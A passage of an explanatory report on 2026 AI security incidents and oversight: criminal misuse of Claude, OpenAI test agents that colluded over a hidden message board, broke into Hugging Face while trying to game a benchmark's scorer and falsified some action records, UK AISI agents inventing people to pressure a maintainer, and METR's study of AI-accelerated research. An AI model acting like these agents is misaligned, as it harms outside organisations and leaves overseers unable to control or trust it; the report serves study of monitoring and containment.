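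Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked where the model had failed, how often people had intervened, and which tasks AI had accelerated compared with ordinary automated tools. Without that comparison, nobody can calculate the uplift, and Klein's estimate of a ten-person team remains the company's judgement.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research laboratories and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. Attackers can use public indicators to learn which computers to abandon, but the critics had the better case for publishing at least some of them. Anthropic had banned the accounts long before 13 November, and the group had good reason to assume it had been discovered. Private sharing also leaves out organisations without such agreements,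 which often have the weakest defences.

Beaumont's point about standard techniques is less damaging. If existing products can detect the techniques, that may be another reason most of the intrusions failed. The concern about scale remains, because one operator who can attack 30 organisations at once will find more of the badly defended ones.

### What the reports of 2026 add

Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of their study year to 56% in the second. More users asked for help with work inside networks they had already entered. The rise is worrying, but it doesn't show how common misuse has become, because the researchers included only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in enough detail. They also accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

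Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report to 10 September. The report's seven subjects include hacking, influence campaigns, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic found that the way of working it had seen in GTG-1002 had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

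One Russian-speaking group, whose targets and methods fitted state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and revised it until it was no longer detected. A Chinese-speaking group that targeted about 50 organisations included two undergraduates. These cases weaken investigators' old rule of thumb that a sophisticated attack points to a well-funded state.

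The report also describes attackers who steal API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use the model. One activist used only stolen keys to run a month-long hacking campaign against European political organisations. Stolen keys are a serious problem for account review because the attacker's requests are mixed with legitimate ones under the customer's name, and a long, trustworthy account history makes the attacker harder to notice. The customer pays for the attacker's use, and blocking the key interrupts an innocent company's service.

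This time Anthropic did publish indicators of compromise for several groups. It reported no hacking misuse of its Fable or Mythos models, and credited safeguards that greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful hacking tasks. The lack of reported misuse is encouraging, but attackers may have found the weaker models good enough, or Anthropic may have failed to detect the misuse. Anthropic chose its most notable cases and gave no total for all misuse, so the report can show what attackers do but not how often.

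Other developers have found similar activity. According to Axios, Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers were using AI to write malware aimed at Ukraine.

### Models with no central monitor

All these findings depend on being able to see how people use the model. When someone runs a private copy of an open-weight model, its developer receives no requests to classify and has no accounts to ban. A company that hosts the model for others can monitor its customers, but an attacker can avoid that company.

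Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones overall, and four to seven months behind on hacking tasks. With the hacking lag counted from September 2025, an open model comparable to the one GTG-1002 used would have arrived between mid-January and mid-April 2026. It could have arrived earlier if the group's version of Claude was already months old. Organisations that first learned of the method in November had roughly two to five months to prepare for attackers using open models, whom no developer could monitor. Anthropic also notes that free software now reproduces much of the framework, which had been the hardest part to build.

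Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she found it odd that a Chinese state group had used a prominent American model. She would have expected a private system, and suggested that the attackers wanted to be seen. They may instead have chosen the model that worked best, which would also explain why they went to such trouble to deceive it. Either way, her argument suggests that developers' threat reports undercount the most careful attackers, who would use private systems.

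The undercount could grow as open models improve. If Anthropic bans fewer hackers next year, its safeguards may have discouraged them, or they may have moved to models that nobody monitors. Anthropic can't tell which from its own records. It would need information from the organisations under attack, and even they may not know which model, if any, the intruder used.

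## Incidents during testing: the OpenAI agents at Hugging Face

Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring its customers, but that kind of monitoring doesn't cover a developer's own tests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to. An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release caused most of the damage.

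### A test that reached a real company

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block customers' hacking requests, because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without internet access.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what the agents did instead in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. In experiments that began on 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some running GPT-5.6 Sol and others the research model. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages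 and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 active on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined anyway. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because the attack looked unauthorised, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

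The forecasts of rare outputs discussed earlier assume that runs are independent, but these runs were not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 10,000 would find a way into a company's systems on its own. Among 20,000 isolated agents, we would expect two intrusions, with an 86% chance of at least one. If the agents can share what they find, those two discoveries are enough to equip hundreds of others. A failure rate measured on isolated agents would therefore have been far too low for this experiment.

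### What the agents were after

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) repeated that explanation a week later. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents focused more on how the scoring program worked than on stealing answers.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving their tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the text, so they spent much of their effort making a false solution look genuine. They searched Hugging Face for records of other test runs, which might have shown how the scoring worked.

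OpenAI's version of the program didn't check how an agent had found the text. Because the agents were wrong about this, many of them kept attacking Hugging Face for days when they already had an answer that would have passed.

How to prevent such incidents depends on why the agents break into other systems. If they do it to find answers, keeping the answers offline can make break-ins less likely. That wouldn't have helped here, because the agents already had the answers. Removing impossible tasks would probably help more, as would rewarding agents for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI has now begun to do in training.

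ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that tasks without a reachable solution contributed to the attack, although the hardest tasks also take the longest and so give an agent more time to look for other routes.

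The evidence about the agents' motives comes mostly from their written reasoning and the records of their actions. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues evaluated were false in places, because agents had found a way to make one command look like another. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, and the agents seemed to aim it at the scoring program rather than at people. The falsification is unlikely to have reversed the finding.

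The limits on the investigation were more serious. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. They took no payment. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted records but could remove non-public information from what they published. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

Their scope did not include earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack, so OpenAI's explanation of where the behaviour came from rests on its own analysis. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised messages had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had rewarded some of the cheating. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes and of whether a developer's planned remedies would work.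 METR accepts that a full investigation could take months.

### Seven weeks of signals

The message board the agents used in July was their second. The table shows how far people's awareness of the agents' activity lagged behind the activity itself.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left messages for one another during training, then reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw instances of both in late May |
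| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal service that supplies software | OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but staff let the test continue |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI discovered the takeover, made repairs and restarted its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not recognise this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and disclosed it on 16 July |
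| 19–20 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to the activity, which it linked to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. The staff who investigated it correctly worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

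That alert came in time by the standard of the first section, because it gave OpenAI two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and stopping a test takes much less than that. The team that noticed the message board in late May did so more than six weeks before the attack. But leaders responsible for security didn't understand the significance of the messages even after the failure in July. OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding the takeover, and the agents were back on the internet a day later.

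Hugging Face did better with less information. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts its security alerts helped flag the intrusion, and the company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions within hours. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the material contained real attack commands. Hugging Face had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run itself. This shows a drawback of filters like those described in earlier sections, which hindered the victim's investigation while OpenAI had switched them off for the attacking agents.

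Hugging Face couldn't tell whose model had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. The alert that led OpenAI to the attack came on 19 July, and was set off by the agents' separate attack on OpenAI's own systems rather than by the one on Hugging Face.

While following up on that alert, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so in response to the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, attributing the attack might have taken much longer.

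### Other incidents, and how long they took to surface

UK AISI had its own incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in total against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

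Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages can't be treated as stable rates for the two models, because the runs influenced one another here too. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

The institute had given these agents internet access to let them download tools, so they didn't have to escape from anything. It had also switched off the developers' hacking filters. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

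The first unsanctioned action was on 25 July, four days after OpenAI publicly took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face. AISI had also reported on 21 July that it found cheating in all its tests of hacking ability. AISI acknowledges that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour. The public report came out on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

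The other known cases came out in quick succession. CyberScoop reports an incident on 29 July, when the security company Irregular was testing an OpenAI model. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet and other organisations' systems during security tests. According to Reuters, Anthropic blamed an outside company's misconfigured test environment. Anadolu news agency reports that the tests dated back to April.

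The table compares the delays. The case at the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is included with its reported dates.

| Incident | Began | Came out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI told Hugging Face | 9 days |
| UK AISI | 25 July | 4 August, in a public report | 10 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, by notification | 84 days |
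| Anthropic's tests | April | 30 July, in a public statement | 3 to 4 months |

The delays in the table have different end points, so we can't use them to rank the organisations. Hugging Face's delay was probably short because it had good monitoring and published within days, and UK AISI's because the testers' own alarm went off while the agents were still running. Without good monitoring by the victim or an alarm on the testers' side, an intrusion can go unnoticed until somebody goes back through old records.

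### Harm before release

A rule requiring safeguards before release would not have applied to the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, because that model would never have reached a release decision. Postponing a launch, which could gain time for the developer in the first section, doesn't help if the model can do harm while its developer is still measuring its capabilities.

Monitoring therefore has to cover training and testing as well. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning in many of its largest training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the incident. UK AISI had no monitoring designed to follow a test as it ran. In both cases, agents with unusually few safeguards had too little supervision.

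OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but it comes from replaying known events after OpenAI had improved the monitors with those events in mind. It also assumes that the people who received the alert would have acted on it, which they did not do on 27 June.

In some ways a developer can monitor its own tests more easily than it can monitor its customers. It owns the records, it can stop any run without cutting off a paying user, and there are few runs. If 700 of 20,000 agents are taking part in an attack, a monitor that flags 99% of them and 0.1% of the rest will flag 693 attackers and about 19 others, so 97% of the flags will be correct. When a classifier with the same accuracy was applied to the customers in the previous section, one flag in a thousand was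 correct.

Detection is harder at the early stage, when only one agent has started to misbehave, because the same monitor raises about 20 false alarms along with the real one. Checking all 21 at ten minutes each would take three and a half hours, which is little time to spend on stopping an attack before hundreds of agents join it. But reading a model's written reasoning has become less dependable as models have advanced, so a developer also needs to monitor what its agents do on the network.

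### Pauses and new rules

By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model. In August it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Greenberg reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer while smaller runs continued. OpenAI wrote on 26 August that it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead with that run. According to its later post *Path to Astra*, the hold lasted until 28 August.

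A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a pause in all other training and testing of its most capable models, and in their use with tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

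OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Outsiders can't check this condition, because it doesn't specify which safeguards or what result would justify confidence. At least part of the pause had ended by mid-November, when OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on sale with stronger monitoring for unauthorised actions. The release doesn't show whether all the suspended training had resumed, or what persuaded OpenAI to restart training.

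OpenAI now requires monitors that read written reasoning for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the GPT-6 Astra class, the requirement also covers any other tool use. The most severe alerts go directly to researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

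That last rule may be the most valuable change, because it would stop a test unless somebody could find a reason to continue. In June, the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Some false alarms will interrupt expensive work under the new rule, and a company in a hurry may be tempted to classify fewer alerts as severe.

Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and briefly halted its internal ones. Reuters reported on 31 August that the external tests had resumed with new safeguards. Anthropic's August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company had paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks.

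UK AISI suspended its riskiest hacking tests until it had made three changes. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute now controls internet access more tightly, monitors tests as they run, and has reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. The NCSC supported this work, and AISI then resumed most of its testing. Later in October, a British minister confirmed that AISI was examining new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

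On 12 October the institute issued technical guidance for developers of the most advanced models. It sets out the practices the institute considers most urgent and how it plans to develop them with industry. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to gaps that appear while developers train and test their models. OpenAI has promised to review its own arrangements with outside testers. It says the points to settle before a test include internet access, reduced safeguards, monitoring and the conditions for stopping.

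In October, the US standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in training and testing. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the practices cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operators' controls. They fall into five phases: preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting.

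One practice is to confirm that agents are contained before they resume work. In July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted its tests, but it had not understood that the agents were cooperating. A developer following the practice would have had to investigate what the agents had been doing as well as how they had got through. Another practice is to notify the government. This is the developer's decision under voluntary guidance, but incident-reporting laws may leave it less choice.

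### The danger of a realistic test

UK AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it, and a test without it could make a model look less dangerous than it is. But internet access also lets an agent reach people who have not agreed to take part in a test.

Biologists can sometimes avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues measured laboratory skills with a virus that would have been harmless even if it had leaked. Hacking tests have no equivalent, because a model that can break into a simulated network has the skills to try the same thing on any real network it can reach. Testers can also rely less on the barriers around a model as it becomes more capable.

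Developers could stop testing models' full hacking ability, or test it only on computers with no connection to anything else. This would protect outsiders, and after July it is a reasonable default for the most capable models. But an agent that can't download ordinary software may fail for reasons that wouldn't affect an attacker, and copying the necessary parts of the internet into a sealed network takes time. OpenAI's agents had no authorised internet access, but their isolation was only partial, with a single exception for software packages, and it wasn't enough.

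Testers can remove some of the hazard with little loss of realism by checking that each task has a solution, telling the agent which systems are out of bounds, and clearing away anything earlier agents left behind. UK AISI had not specifically told its agents to avoid deceiving people. OpenAI found that its research model's tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software set-up.

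Such instructions can also lower the score. A model that obeys them may avoid a line of attack that a criminal would use, and its testers would then underestimate what it could do for him. One solution is to test twice, with strict instructions wherever the agent can reach real systems and without them only in a sealed simulation. UK AISI ran the second kind of test on GPT-6 Astra in September and recorded unrequested attacks without exposing a real target.

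Real-time monitoring involves less of a trade-off than filters, which change the result by preventing the model from using its full abilities. A monitor that only watches doesn't affect the measurement until somebody has to stop the run, and by the time a run is about to harm an outsider, the testers have usually learned enough from it. Monitoring mainly requires staff and computing power, which cost little compared with the training runs that OpenAI had to delay afterwards.

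## An outside assessment of AI-driven progress: METR at Anthropic

METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, to study how fast the company's models were improving and how much of that speed came from the models' own work on their successors. This danger develops more slowly than the one Wijk and colleagues studied at OpenAI, where they had six days to find out what a group of agents had done.

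### Why speed is a hazard

Thresholds for weapons and hacking describe what a model could help someone do. Faster research is not harmful by itself, but it leaves less time to find and contain other dangers.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, podcast host Luisa Rodriguez describes the loop that worries researchers, recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build better AI systems. A developer uses its best model for coding and experiments, so the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work. Each round leaves less time to check a new model before it helps build another. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which this loop compresses many years of progress into months.

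If the pace of progress doubled, every margin that depends on it would last half as long. At the slower growth rate used earlier, a safety buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute lasts 7.9 months. With twice as many doublings per year, it would last about four months. A developer that tested at every threefold increase would have less than seven weeks' notice instead of 13, and the developer in the first section needed all 13 weeks to build its safeguards.

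A developer that knows about the change can test more often, but some tests are hard to speed up. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and a faster model wouldn't have made their cells grow more quickly. AI may also speed up safety research, in which case developers lose less time than calculated here.

### What METR could see

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The staff survey behind the conclusion was small and coarse, and the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see.

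For the new assessment, Anthropic shared with METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and its own analyses of the speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list at length. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases.

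Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

### Calculating a change of pace

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Naam also used. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he couldn't get a clear explanation of how the two indexes differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the top end.

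To compare two periods, an analyst can fit one line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the slopes:

R = points gained per year after the date / points gained per year before it

As a hypothetical example, if Anthropic's best score rose by 15 points a year until October 2025 and by 28.5 points in the year after, R would be 28.5 / 15 = 1.9.

METR's real estimate was also 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying this means benchmark performance improved about as much in the past year as in the two years before it. Weighing all its evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.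 METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The ratio R is sensitive to errors in either slope. If the true earlier rate in the example were 18 points a year, R would fall to 1.6. If the latest models' scores were three points too high, it would fall to 1.7. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

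The choice of date also matters, because picking the point where the line seems to bend tends to exaggerate the bend. Calling progress "twice as fast" assumes that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

One of them included models from all developers and gave only 1.4. METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case their scores are a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

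The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify. METR's tests in November found much weaker results on work that needs judgement, so research as a whole may have sped up less than the index. The index could also understate the speed-up. METR notes that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

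### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Taken literally, that means AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase in Anthropic's pace, which would have been about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI's help, rather than 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

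Employees' own estimates suggest a far larger effect. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and individual productivity gains don't necessarily translate into equal gains for the company.

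Part of the gap between 12 and 1.9 has a simple explanation. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and it doesn't multiply when they write code faster. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, 12 times the labour would make progress 3.9 times as fast. Anthropic would need only about 3.2 times the labour to make progress 1.9 times as fast.

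Other evidence is roughly compatible with that number, though none of it is strong. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculated, on standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the earlier Mythos model made researchers even four times as productive across all their work.

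Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will buy more computing power for their experiments, so some of the extra progress is due to that purchase. He puts AI's share below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because experiments use computing power too.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause. If Anthropic expanded its research compute because AI had made the experiments worth running, then AI also indirectly caused the progress that came from the added compute. But as Tadepalli himself concludes, a regulator has good reason to separate the effect of compute from the effect of AI use, because it can limit computing power more easily than it can limit how researchers use a model.

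### What the unreleased models changed

Anthropic's statements moved towards METR's figure over the autumn.

| Source, 2026 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Research significantly faster, but not by a factor of 2 |
| August risk report, private version | Central estimate just below 2 |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
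| METR, November | 1.9 |

The entries don't all use the same baseline. Benzinga (2026) reports that the August comparison was with how fast the work would go without AI, whereas METR's 1.9 compares the present with the past. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, work that is 1.9 times as fast as in the past is only about 1.6 times as fast as it would be now without AI, so the public statement could have been true as worded.

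The public report was still misleading about how close the company was to a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version called it plausible that Anthropic had already exceeded that factor, although the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

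METR attributes the increase from 1.7 to 1.9 to its inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR calls them Models 2, 3 and 4. The Indian Express reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

The change is small compared with the confidence interval, so METR did not refute the Haiku card. The newer models matter more for determining what kind of change took place. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump, after which progress continued at its old rate.

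In the same invented example, suppose the index either jumped 7.5 points in April 2026 and otherwise kept rising by 15 points a year, or rose steadily by 30 points a year from October 2025.

| Date | Gain since October 2025 with a single jump | Gain with a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 15 | 15 |
| July 2026 | 18.75 | 22.5 |
| October 2026 | 22.5 | 30 |

The two histories are identical in April, and in July an ordinary measurement error could hide the difference between them. The difference is clearest in the autumn models, but nobody outside the company could test them. A forecaster who relies on public releases will therefore tend to notice a lasting change in the pace of progress several months late.

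### The evidence readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version, and METR had the right to disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the removed information. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but it wrote that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

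Readers can follow the argument from the index, with its interval and its weaknesses, but they have to trust METR for much of the reasoning behind the 80%. They also have to trust its finding that no shortage of data, computing power or new algorithms was likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that finding, having changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more information.

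thezvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and members of its team disagreed with one another. Hidden evidence that experts read in different ways doesn't clearly strengthen the conclusion.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he justified them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing what drives the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was studying.

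This is a good reason to hide a training method, but a weaker one to hide numbers that show only how fast Anthropic is moving. KSL reports that the redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. Commercial interest and public safety both favor redaction here, so an outsider can't tell which one led to a particular deletion.

Work of this kind does not always require this much redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger from AI agents inside four companies, including Anthropic, states that except where noted, no further redactions were important to its conclusions. Information about what causes faster progress is probably worth more to a competitor than a description of internal safeguards.

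Others could check METR's judgement even if the evidence stays unpublished. Anthropic could let a second group read the full report and say whether it agrees. Another option is for Congress to subpoena the company, which the journalist Kelsey Piper suggested and thezvi endorses.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version effective from July 2026, contains a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI automating that research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

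Shortly before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

Some of the wording supports her, since Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and the automation only has to be a plausible cause. METR's estimate of 80% easily meets the second condition, and a share somewhat below half might too.

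Other parts of METR's assessment are compatible with Anthropic's position. METR compared the company's present pace with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025, but the policy uses the fastest sustained rate as the baseline. If that rate was 10% higher than METR's baseline, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.7. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities.

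An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is too wide to settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold for AI-driven progress, so the practical question is whether the protections are ready. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time it reaches the threshold, and to monitor all of its AI development. In 2025 it activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed another threshold. The same reasoning would favour treating this one as crossed.

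In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. METR also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, though crossing it would not mean that a catastrophe was close.

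Cotra is more worried about what comes next. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. That would require each gain in speed to produce another without diminishing returns. METR sees a significant risk of further acceleration, but one year of data about a change in slope isn't enough to show that the slope will keep changing.

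### Slowing down

If AI progress crosses a threshold for speed, the obvious response is to slow down. Anthropic's early policy combined a safety buffer with a commitment to pause development if safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, the news site Semafor reported that the company had dropped that commitment. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

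Tom's Hardware similarly reported in June that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rival laboratories at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would change who leads but have no wider benefit.

That argument has some force when competitors are only months behind. But a willingness to stop also made a late warning tolerable. If a developer won't stop and its research has doubled in speed, it has to build safeguards in half the time.

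On 12 September, a month into METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace at which it improves its models. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed. METR's result doesn't show whether Anthropic followed its own advice, because at least one of the unreleased models had finished training before the essay appeared, and a change in the last few weeks would barely affect a slope fitted to a whole year.

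McCandlish responded to the assessment by promising that in the coming weeks the company would give its own analysis of its speed. It would also explain where Anthropic stood against its scaling policy and describe new steps on safety and security.

### Placing assessors inside companies

Amodei's essay also proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. McCandlish says METR's work began well before Anthropic's commitment and is separate from it, but illustrates why such evaluators are useful. The table compares embedding evaluators with the visits METR has already made.

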